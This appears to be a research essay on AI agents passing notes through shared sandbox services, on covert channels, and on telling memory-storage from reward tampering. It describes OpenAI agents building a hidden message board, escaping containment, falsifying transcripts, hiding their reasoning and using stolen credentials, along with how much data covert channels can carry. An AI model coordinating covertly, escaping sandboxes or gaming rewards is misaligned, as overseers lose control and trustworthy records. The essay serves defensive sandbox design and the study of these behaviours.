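Krueger and colleagues identified two likely reasons why agents learned to cooperate and tested each separately. One is that selection can operate over a longer period than the learner's own updates. When they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximized total reward over several steps, agents again learned to cooperate, but they did not when the algorithm maximized reward over only one step.

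The other reason is that an agent's current action is correlated with its past ones, so an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago and tends to be in a better situation. The researchers showed this using Q-learning without a population, with an agent that valued only immediate rewards. Defecting earns about −½ during periods when the agent mostly defects, while cooperating earns about 0 during periods when it mostly cooperates. If the agent averages over both periods, cooperating can look as good as defecting, even though defecting would always earn ½ more at that moment.

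In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent ended up cooperating most of the time, but only because the researchers gave it a favourable start, including an invented memory of having defected and earned −½. Without that kind of start, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also tested context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that each learner's cooperation improves a different learner's next reward. This reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary training in most cases, although it remained as high as 20% in one set-up with a small population and very frequent replacement. The Q-learning agents no longer cooperated most of the time in any run.

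A note that helps only another episode resembles the swapped condition, because the writer does not benefit. The experiment therefore suggests that selection among competing learners would not usually favour such notes. But if a developer runs several versions of a model, each in its own shared sandbox, and keeps the one with the highest average score, this selection among whole models may favour a version whose agents help each other. There appears to be no published evidence that this happened at OpenAI.

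Context swapping also failed in a more complicated test, in which a simulated news recommender was scored on how well it predicted users' clicks. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made users' interests change faster and further. Swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable because the groups of users became less alike, so a good recommendation for one group could be a bad one for another.

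None of these learners left information for anyone to read. The agent in the game could not see its previous action, so the experiments show how training can reward a delayed benefit, not how agents come to write notes. To study notes, researchers could train copies of a language model in a shared sandbox and vary whether replies can arrive before the writer's episode ends. If agents with no collaboration training learned to write only when they could get replies, the reward within their own episodes would probably explain it. If they learned to write even when no reply could reach them, the researchers would have to look for an incentive that spans episodes.

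## What this means for sandboxing

OpenAI's agents used Artifactory as a message board without needing the internet. One agent wrote a message there and another read it, all inside the research environment. A firewall can stop only traffic that tries to cross it, so blocking internet access does not isolate runs that can all write to the same internal service.

If *n* runs share one such service, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of runs could exchange messages, or 499,500 pairs for 1,000 runs. The service may also have outside connections. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, and agents with no direct internet access found ways to make it fetch other things. OpenAI now treats shared services as possible "transitive paths" out of a sandbox.

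### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied this kind of leak since Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that none of the data reaches the program's owner. The program could save the data in a file for the owner to collect. It could also signal to a second program run by the owner, either by locking and unlocking a file that the second program keeps checking, or by varying how heavily it loads the computer, which measurably changes the second program's speed.

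Lampson used the term "covert channel" for routes like the last one, which nobody meant to carry information. Later researchers used the term more broadly and distinguished storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes something that the receiver can look up, such as a directory name or the lamp in the T-maze. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes. A delay leaves no record, so the sender and receiver usually have to be running at the same time.

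Lampson worried about programs that their owners had designed to leak information. Nobody designed OpenAI's agents to pass messages through Artifactory, but the defender's task is much the same because it still depends on what one program can change and another can observe.

### How much a file name can hold

A service that lets agents create empty directories also lets them store data, because they choose the directory names. If each character can be any of 64 symbols, it carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so a 200-character name carries 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. That is more than enough for the request for a protein file that began the first message board. A thousand such names hold 150,000 bytes, or roughly 25,000 words of English.

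Restricting the names reduces this capacity without removing it. If an agent can only pick one name from an approved list of 1,000, its choice carries about 10 bits, or 1/120 as much as an unrestricted name. Sending files would become impractical, but 10 bits is still ten times what the agent in the T-maze needs.

### A matrix for a training sandbox

Richard Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a systematic way to look for these channels. The analyst lists the properties of every shared resource, including its name, size and locks as well as its contents. The analyst then marks which operations can change each property and which can reveal it. If one program can change a property and another can detect the change, there may be a channel between them.

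The analyst also has to trace indirect routes. If an agent cannot open a log, but a program copies the log's last line to a status page the agent can read, then the agent can still observe part of the log.

The table below is a simplified matrix for an imaginary training sandbox where all runs share a package cache and a log folder. Each machine handles one run at a time and reuses its task directory for the next run. The training program creates a new reward file for every episode.

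| Resource | Who can change it | Who can observe it | Who could receive a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package cache | Any run, by creating an entry or downloading a package | Every run | Any current or later run |
| Task directory | The run using it | That run and the next one on the machine | The same run or the next |
| Log folder | The logging program, which records what each run does | Staff and every run | Any current or later run |
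| Reward file | The scoring program and the run | The run and the training program | The same run |

There are four basic ways to break a channel: prevent writing, reset the resource between episodes, give each run its own copy, or prevent read-back. How well each works depends on the resource.

| Resource | No write access | Reset between episodes | Separate copy per run | No read-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
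| Package cache | Works if downloads leave no visible trace | Stops messages to later episodes only | Stops messages between runs | Agents cannot install packages |
| Task directory | Agents cannot do their work | Stops messages to the next run | Stops messages to the next run | Agents cannot do their work |
| Log folder | Not possible, because the log records agents' actions | Stops messages to later episodes, but staff need a copy elsewhere | Stops messages between runs | Closes the channel |
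| Reward file | Stops false entries | Already in place | Already in place | Closes the channel |

The safest package cache is probably a read-only copy that staff fill in advance. An ordinary cache saves a package when someone first requests it, so even an agent that only downloads software changes what others can see. PHASEONE10841 learned this way that other agents were using Artifactory. A read-only copy prevents this, but an agent that needs a missing package gets stuck, and the stuck agents were the ones that looked for help.

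Agents have to read and write in their task directories, so the designer can only give each run a new directory and delete it afterwards. An agent can still leave notes there for itself during the run, which is usually harmless.

Agents inevitably influence logs but seldom need to read old ones, so the logging program can send its records to a store that only staff can open. This would disadvantage some agents, such as the one in Saha's experiment that recovered ten lost facts from its session files. A designer who removes this access may need to provide another form of memory.

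Only the scoring program should be able to write to the reward file. That would prevent false entries, but it would not stop the agent in the corridor from taking steps that slightly reduce its reward and then reading its last reward as a reminder. Those entries are accurate, so the only way to prevent this is to keep the agent from seeing its reward. The write restriction is still needed if the file is hidden, because an agent might be able to damage a file that it can't read.

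OpenAI's first clean-up deleted the old messages but left agents able to create directories, and the agents had a new message board the day after the evaluations restarted. A matrix could have exposed the problem, but only if the analyst had listed directory names, and not just file contents, as something an agent could change.

### What OpenAI changed after July

On July 20, OpenAI cut off its agents' access to Artifactory, and it later removed the service from their environment. This closed the message board and the route to the internet through Artifactory, but it also took away the agents' source of software packages. OpenAI began to require a small virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, for each run in this environment. At first, OpenAI also blocked all outgoing network traffic.

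OpenAI's August plan put two independent layers of network controls around high-risk runs, one at the sandbox and one around the whole group of machines, so if one fails, the other should still hold. OpenAI also said it was isolating, restricting or replacing the support services that agents could still reach. Most of the plan concerns routes to the internet, but the changes to support services could also keep runs from leaving messages for one another.

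OpenAI also changed how staff should respond. In June, on-call staff learned that agents were using Artifactory as a message board but let the evaluation continue. Under its August plan, OpenAI is setting escalation rules for warning signs that include unauthorized coordination between runs. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says its new monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

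The work delayed training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

The new controls still had gaps. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), adds that the agent was doing an ordinary search task and contacted an outside chatbot when it got stuck. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person responded about three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run went on for about two and a half hours.

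OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. A few days before resuming, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A resource matrix would fit well in such documentation.

### An offline copy of the web

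In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that its agents now practise on an offline collection of saved and indexed web pages. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese article, OpenAI uses this collection for all reinforcement learning on its frontier models. Agents can still search, browse, run code and operate a computer. Agents permitted to work together can share designated resources, but OpenAI keeps everything else separate.

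An agent that searches an offline collection cannot create a public page on a shopping site, as agents taking BrowseComp did, or post anything on a live website. But it also can't look up today's news, use a site missing from the collection or practise on a service that responds to its actions. The collection must also be read-only, because if it recorded agents' searches where other agents could see them, it would create the same kind of channel as the shopping pages.

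The offline sandbox still has some outside connections, because OpenAI's own systems need them for measurements, logs and logins. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the sandbox, agents reached an outside address through one of these services. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems they found.

The tests also covered communication between agents in separate virtual machines on the same physical computer, with no network connection between them and no shared files they could write to. The agents still exchanged test messages through their effects on resources the machines shared. In most of these tests, the researchers had told the agents which channel to try or how to encode a message, but in one the agents had only a broad list of weaknesses to work from.

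These results show that agents can communicate when someone asks them to, not that they would do so during an ordinary task. Most of the channels were also slow and hard to use, as 凤凰网 notes. Slowness protects against copying large files, but less so against short signals. A developer who wants to rule out channels like these can put each run on its own physical machine, but the same hardware will then support far fewer agents.

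### What the November document adds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. The fullest account of it available here is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It monitors everything its frontier models produce at this stage, and its systems should automatically stop a run if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

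OpenAI has also built a central system called the Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. For frontier research, output also stops if the Control Room fails.

Stopping agents quickly limits how much they can exchange. In the first three hours of the main July board, agents posted about 6.6 messages a minute. At that rate, they would post about 1,000 messages in the two and a half hours that the September run continued, but only about four in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system orders the stop. If monitors take 15 minutes to notice a new board, agents could already have posted about 100 messages.

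OpenAI relies less on isolation once its staff start using a model for their own work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack workspace, its source code and its internal systems. Staff need these tools, but each adds a row to the resource matrix. Slack, for example, is a lasting message store that many agents may be able to read and write. OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a major change in risk and relies more on alignment tests, automatic classifiers and monitoring. It still monitors all of its frontier models' output, especially for attempts to send confidential data to unauthorized destinations.

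### Removing broken tasks and supplying memory

Sandboxing and monitoring limit the channels available to agents. A designer can also give agents less reason to use them, starting by finding and fixing tasks that agents cannot complete. The two tasks behind the first traces in May both depended on files that the agents could not reach. A program that checked from inside the sandbox whether every file and link in a task was available might have caught both.

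Finding every broken task is harder. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but that unreliable infrastructure and small configuration errors make this difficult at the scale of its training runs. It could have removed the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved, but some of these may be possible, and very hard tasks are needed to find a new model's limits. Isolation can also break tasks, so whenever a designer removes a package service or a live website, someone has to check which tasks depended on it.

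Giving agents a permitted memory could remove another reason for them to write in the wrong place. If OpenAI's agents had had a private folder that survived container resets and that the system deleted at the end of the episode, they could have backed up their notes there without connecting one run to another. The designer should provide this memory during training too, because Luo and colleagues' agents coped much better with a restricted memory if they had trained with it.

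Private memory does not help an agent that wants a missing file or another agent's advice. There also seems to be no published test of whether agents with good private memory use shared channels less.

### A way to report a broken task

An agent given a broken task needs an acceptable way to respond. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether coding agents would cheat less if they had a tool for reporting faults. She used nine programming problems whose checking programs had faults, such as rejecting some correct solutions. Eight models from five companies attempted each problem five times in each condition, for 360 runs per condition.

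Gomez varied whether agents had the reporting tool and whether they had a written policy against cheating. She counted a run as reward hacking if the agent edited the test files or hardcoded the expected output instead of computing it. Editing the test files counted even if the agent's solution was correct.

| What agents had | Runs with reward hacking | Hardcoded answers | Edited test files |
|---|---|---|---|
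| Neither | 85 (23.6%) | 50 | 35 |
| Reporting tool | 54 (15.0%) | 32 | 22 |
| Policy | 35 (9.7%) | 12 | 23 |
| Both | 19 (5.3%) | 4 | 15 |

The tool cut the rate of hacking to 64% of its original level, and the policy cut it to 41%. If these effects were independent, together they should have reduced the rate to about 6.2%, close to the 5.3% that Gomez found. One sentence in the prompt telling agents not to cheat reduced the rate only to 16.9%. Agents with both the tool and the policy solved about as many problems as agents with neither (52.5% against 50.6%), at no detectable extra cost.

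The combination reduced hardcoded answers by 92% but edits to test files by only 57%, so designers worried about agents changing files that affect their scores should still lock those files. All 19 remaining cases involved Google's two Gemini models. When given only the tool or only the policy, one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more than it had originally.

The reports were also useful for repairing tasks. Of the 154 that agents filed, 153 correctly identified the fault. When agents had the tool, monitoring the agents' reasoning and code comments found the fault in 38.2% of runs, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3%. Without the tool, agents rarely mentioned faults in their final answers, though they could have.

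The experiment leaves some doubt about the tool's own effect, because its instructions told agents that reporting a fault was always better than gaming the tests. Gomez acknowledges she did not separate the tool's effect from that of this advice. She also left out six models that cheated too rarely in a preliminary test, so 23.6% is not a typical rate for current models. Her agents worked alone on problems they could solve, so the results do not show that a reporting tool would stop agents with impossible tasks from setting up a message board.

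Agents may also need a reason to stop once they have reported a fault. Gomez notes that OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. The reward has to depend on whether the report is right. Suppose an agent would solve a sound task 20% of the time, and a successful solution earns 1. If every report earned 0.5, the agent would do best to report every task as broken. If only confirmed faults earned 0.5, and the agent thought a task was broken with probability *b*, reporting would be better than continuing only when

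0.5*b* > 0.2(1 − *b*)

which means that *b* has to be more than about 29%. This leaves out cheating, which could still pay better than either choice if it often succeeded.

Many agents can write to a reporting tool, so it needs its own row in the resource matrix. Agents should be able to send reports but not read one another's, and the automatic reply should not depend on what other agents have reported. Staff also need to check that the reports are true. Gomez cites research in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors, and OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions when they thought a scorer would read them.

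## How to tell storage from tampering

Locking a reward file prevents false entries, but it doesn't explain why an agent tried to make one. Suppose an agent in the T-maze adds a line reading +0.01 to its reward file. The agent's reason doesn't determine whether this counts as tampering, but it does affect what the agent is likely to do next.

### Five reasons for the same line

If the agent is trying to raise its score, it should prefer entries that increase the total, add them as often as it can, and ignore them afterwards. It would have no reason to make the entry depend on which way the sign pointed.

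If an agent is using a file to store information, what it writes should depend on something it will need later but will no longer be able to see. It should also read the file before acting on that information. It might write an entry even if doing so slightly lowers its score.

A message to another agent also depends on what the writer knows, but the writer doesn't need to read it again. The message should appear where other agents are likely to look, and it may include a name or a request.

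An agent probing the system writes something, often arbitrary, to find out what happens, and checks the result soon afterwards. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL". The output was instead "SPOOFTEST", which came from a hidden command the agent had set up. The word contained no information about the task, but it showed the agent that it could falsify its record, so a probe can be preparation for tampering.

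The agent may also be confused. It might write to the wrong file, or mistake its own entry for a fact, as the model in Anthropic's 2024 experiment did with the number 999. If the agent is confused, the entry should have no stable link to either the score or the task.

It helps to describe the act before choosing among these reasons. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into ten main categories. One is "memory", which covers storing, updating and discarding information in places such as scratchpads and to-do lists. Two of the researchers independently labelled 20 new sentences and agreed closely on the main categories, but the sentences came from research papers that had already interpreted the agents' behaviour. An analyst looking at a reward file would have to decide that the agent was using it as a scratchpad before applying the "memory"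 label.

### What current detectors would record

Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether a write that only stores information counts. Under the broad definition in *AI Finds A Way*, a note in a reward file could qualify if it helped the agent succeed. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) requires the agent to maximize the measured reward while lowering the true one, so a harmless note would not qualify.

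Detecting tampering requires turning such definitions into rules. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to check whether agents had cheated on command-line tasks. The judge could search the task files and the full transcript. They prompted it to look for edits to tests, copying from the reference solution, and writes to either of two reward files, and to pass any agent that solved the task legitimately or "did not achieve reward".

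These instructions don't cover an agent that solved the task honestly but left a note in a reward file, so the judge might fail it for the write or pass it for the solution. Bhandari and colleagues judged only the 2,300 successful attempts, so nobody would have checked for such a note in the 1,260 failed ones. The judge flagged 17 attempts, and none of the 12 that the paper describes involved writing to a reward file. This is evidence that successful cheating was rare, but not that agents rarely wrote to reward files.

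*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) relies on logs of what agents read, write and run. It defines tampering as changing code or data used in the evaluation in order to change what the evaluation measures, but its rules treat a write to any file in the task folder as a tampering attempt. The paper also requires that an action plausibly target the measured reward, but the exceptions it describes are for harmless exploration, such as listing a directory. A private note in the task folder would therefore probably count as tampering, even though it doesn't fit the definition. If a run falls into several categories and one of them is tampering, its main label is tampering.

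In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) give agents a text game and a simulated file system that contains hidden opportunities to cheat, such as a file with the solution. Their program flags an agent that reads the solution, exploits a planted bug, reads an opponent's instructions or adds text to what the opponent sees. It does not flag an agent for writing a note in an ordinary file.

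One of the planted files, agents_runtime_reminders.json, is an exception. Whatever an agent writes there appears in its opponent's view on every turn. An agent that took the name literally and left itself a reminder would trigger the same flag as one trying to manipulate its opponent. Across 12 models, agents wrote to this file in an average of 3.8% of the three-game runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.4%.

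*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) combines three methods for programming tasks: checking for edited test files, running tests that the agent never saw, and asking an AI judge. An agent that solved the problem and left a note in a test file would trigger the first check but pass the second. Together, these results would show that the agent had changed a protected file but didn't need the change to pass.

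| Detector | What it examines | Likely record of a private note in a protected file, if the agent solved the task honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | Successful attempts, with an AI judge | Unclear |
| Thaman | Logged actions and files | Tampering attempt |
| Roth and colleagues | Use of planted content | Nothing, unless the opponent sees the note |
| Gabor and colleagues | Test edits, unseen tests and an AI judge | An edited file, a pass on the unseen tests and an uncertain verdict from the judge |

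A rule based on actions can also depend on what a message instructs its reader to do. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that shared a computing cluster and could message each other. Its detector counts messages that impersonate the system, such as one that told another agent to cancel its own jobs to avoid losing its account. A truthful note about when a job would finish would not count, although it could be sent through the same channel.

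### How often the rules are wrong

Thaman checked the benchmark's rules by reviewing 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were false positives, in which the agent had listed a directory but not used what it found. Thaman found no hacks among the unflagged runs.

This is weak evidence about how the rules treat storage. Tampering made up about 19% of the exploits, so the flagged sample probably contained only about ten cases. The check for missed hacks is also weaker than it looks. If 5.8% of unflagged runs contained a hack, a random sample of 50 would still have a 5% chance of containing none. The rules flagged 6.5% of runs on average, so they could have missed nearly as many hacks as they found.

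The labelled examples that researchers use to test AI judges have a similar gap. Harbor hosts a set of 1,000 agent transcripts, of which 469 contain cheating that targets the testing software, 373 contain cheating within the task, 4 are refusals, and 154 are clean. The set has no separate label for an agent writing to a forbidden place only to store something, so a judge could do well on it without being able to recognise this behaviour.

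Wijk and colleagues' results show that estimates of tampering depend heavily on how it is defined. Their figure of at least 20% for agents interested in altering transcripts came from a strict classifier. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which included other ways of tampering with the scorer, came to about 50%. Their search for falsified actions also missed some by PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the main message board.

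### Tests that separate the reasons

To find out why an agent writes to a file, a researcher can change what the write achieves. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the agent knows about the change or has had time to learn from it.

| Change | Raising the score | Storing information | Informing another agent | Probing | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score ignores the write | Writing stops | Continues | Continues | Stops once the agent has its answer | No clear change |
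| The writer cannot read it back | Continues | Stops | Continues | Stops if the agent needs to see the result | No clear change |
| Other agents cannot read it | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues | No clear change |
| The writer gets a permitted private memory | Continues | Moves to the new memory | Continues | Continues | May stop if the agent was looking for a notes file |
| The hidden task information changes | Same content | Different content | Different content if the reader needs to know | Same content | No clear pattern |

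Hidden task information is anything the agent learned earlier and needs later but can no longer see, such as the direction of the sign. To test whether an entry depends on this information, the researcher should run pairs of episodes that differ only in that information. The entry doesn't have to be readable, because an agent can store one bit by choosing whether to write, when to write, or which of two meaningless words to use.

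As with the signals in Lowe and colleagues' games, the entry's dependence on the sign doesn't show that anyone uses the entry. A researcher should also change the entry after the agent writes it and see whether the agent acts differently.

A private memory won't help an agent that is trying to tell someone about a broken task. The equivalent test for that agent is to give it a proper way to report the fault, such as the tool in Gomez's experiment.

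### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A sign in a T-maze points left or right with equal probability, and a correct turn earns a reward of 1. At the entrance, the agent can write a single line of +0.01 to the reward file, for a penalty of 0.002. The agent can see the file at the junction, and the training program sums the lines at the end.

The researcher finds that the agent adds the line in 96% of episodes when the sign points left and in 4% when it points right. At the junction, it turns left if the line is there and right if it isn't. Its chance of a correct turn is therefore

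½ + ½(0.96 − 0.04) = 0.96

An agent interested only in the extra 0.01 would add the line every time. This agent usually leaves it out when the sign points right, giving up a net gain of 0.008. If the agent always added the line, it could no longer use the line as a reminder, and its chance of a correct turn would fall to 50%.

The researcher then retrains copies of the agent under different conditions.

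| Condition during retraining | Adds the line after "left" | Adds the line after "right" | Correct turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| Score ignores the line | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| Agent cannot read the file | 97% | 97% | 50% |
| Agent gets a notes file | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Score ignores the line, and agent cannot read the file | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Score ignores the line, and agent gets a notes file | 2% | 2% | 98% |

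When the score ignores the line, the agent keeps using it in the same way, so its value as a reminder is enough to sustain the behaviour. When the agent can't read the file, it writes nearly twice as often, but the lines no longer depend on the sign, and the agent adds them for the extra reward. Someone who only counted lines might wrongly conclude that the agent had never used them as memory.

The notes file has the same effect. Once the agent has a better place for its reminder, it no longer has to leave the reward file alone when the sign points right, so adding memory without protecting the score has increased the number of false entries. Only the last condition removes both reasons to write to the reward file and still lets the agent find its way.

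### When the tests mislead

As the example shows, an agent can benefit from one write in two ways. If either benefit alone is enough to make writing worthwhile, removing the other may leave the behaviour unchanged or even increase it. The researcher therefore has to remove each benefit separately and then both together.

Habit can also make it hard to tell why an agent writes. Before retraining, the agent in the example would keep adding the line after most left signs in all six conditions, because its policy was already fixed. Blocking its view of the file would immediately reduce its correct turns to 50%, but it would keep writing. Retraining eventually removes a habit that no longer increases reward, though this may take a long time if writing reduces reward only slightly. If writing doesn't reduce reward at all, training may never remove the habit.

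Retraining also changes the agent being studied. It shows which incentives can sustain the behaviour, but the original agent may have learned it for a different reason. With a language model, researchers can sometimes avoid retraining by explaining how the incentives have changed, but this works only if the model believes the explanation.

OpenAI's July agents show why an agent's beliefs matter. Their scorer never read the transcripts they tried to falsify, so the first test in the table was in effect already in place, and the agents made the edits anyway. Someone who didn't know what the agents believed could have concluded that they weren't trying to influence the score. Some agents also deleted local logs that they thought the scorer probably wouldn't use, in case it helped.

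Many of these tests also require access to the agent after the incident, which Wijk and colleagues did not have for the main July model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones. Investigators would mainly ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. To answer these questions with experiments, they will need companies to preserve the model and its environment as well as the transcripts.

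### What an agent's reasoning can add

Written reasoning can be strong evidence when it is specific. One July agent considered making a false transcript that left out how it had found the flag, so that the scorer might use it instead of the real one. This is hard to mistake for a private reminder. The agents also seemed to think that the scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning, so they had less reason to disguise it.

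In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale. The agents often described the exploits as practical shortcuts. One agent considered changing the number of iterations in a speed test and reasoned that this would be simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm. Such a statement shows how the agent expected to improve its result, even though the agent never called it cheating.

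The other 28% gave no explicit rationale, so silence is weak evidence of innocence. Suppose a researcher initially thinks that score-seeking and storage are equally likely. If a score-seeking agent states its aim 72% of the time and an agent that is storing information never mentions the score, silence reduces the probability of score-seeking from 50% to

0.28 / (0.28 + 1) ≈ 22%

This calculation assumes that agents don't hide their aims. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes earlier research in which OpenAI's o3-mini first learned to rewrite grading scripts openly. Under stronger training pressure, it learned to write reasoning that concealed its intention, while still cheating at a high rate. If such an agent stated its aim only 10% of the time, silence would reduce the probability of tampering from 50% to about 47%.

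People and models can also misread what an agent wrote, as the dispute over Anthropic's 2024 samples showed. Wijk and colleagues describe a July agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private project on Hugging Face, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst that summarised the episode did not make the deception clear. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the episode was, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

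Roth and colleagues treat repeated hacking as further evidence of intent. In their longer runs, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Repetition makes an accident less likely, but it doesn't distinguish score-seeking from storage, since an agent that uses a file as memory also returns to it repeatedly. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a planted file out of curiosity and that a weaker model may trigger a planted bug by mistake.

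### What follows if the agent was storing information

Evidence of storage weakens the case that an agent is seeking reward in unintended ways. If the agent's entries in a file match the hidden information, and they stop when it has a private memory and the score ignores the file, the lack of a memory explains the behaviour well. An agent trying to raise its score would be more likely to look for another weakness in the scoring. A developer who treats storage and tampering alike could misjudge how the model will behave elsewhere.

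However, the write can do harm whatever its purpose. In the invented example, 1,000 episodes would contain about 500 false lines, which would add 5 to a total of about 960. The error is only about 0.5%, but nearly all of it falls in episodes where the sign points left. Someone comparing the agent's results for the two signs would see a difference that isn't real. A note that stores task information will often distort records this way, because it has to vary with the task to be useful.

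The note can also reach other agents if the file survives the episode or other runs can read it, as happened with notes in OpenAI's package repository. An operator therefore has good reason to restore the record and close the channel before anyone has established why the agent wrote the note.

The motive matters more when the developer decides how to change the model or its environment. Penalizing every write to the reward file might stop the entries, but an agent that still needs to remember the sign might store it in another file that the detector doesn't watch. If the agent was using the file for storage, the developer should provide a private memory and protect the score, since the invented agent made more false entries when it received only the memory.
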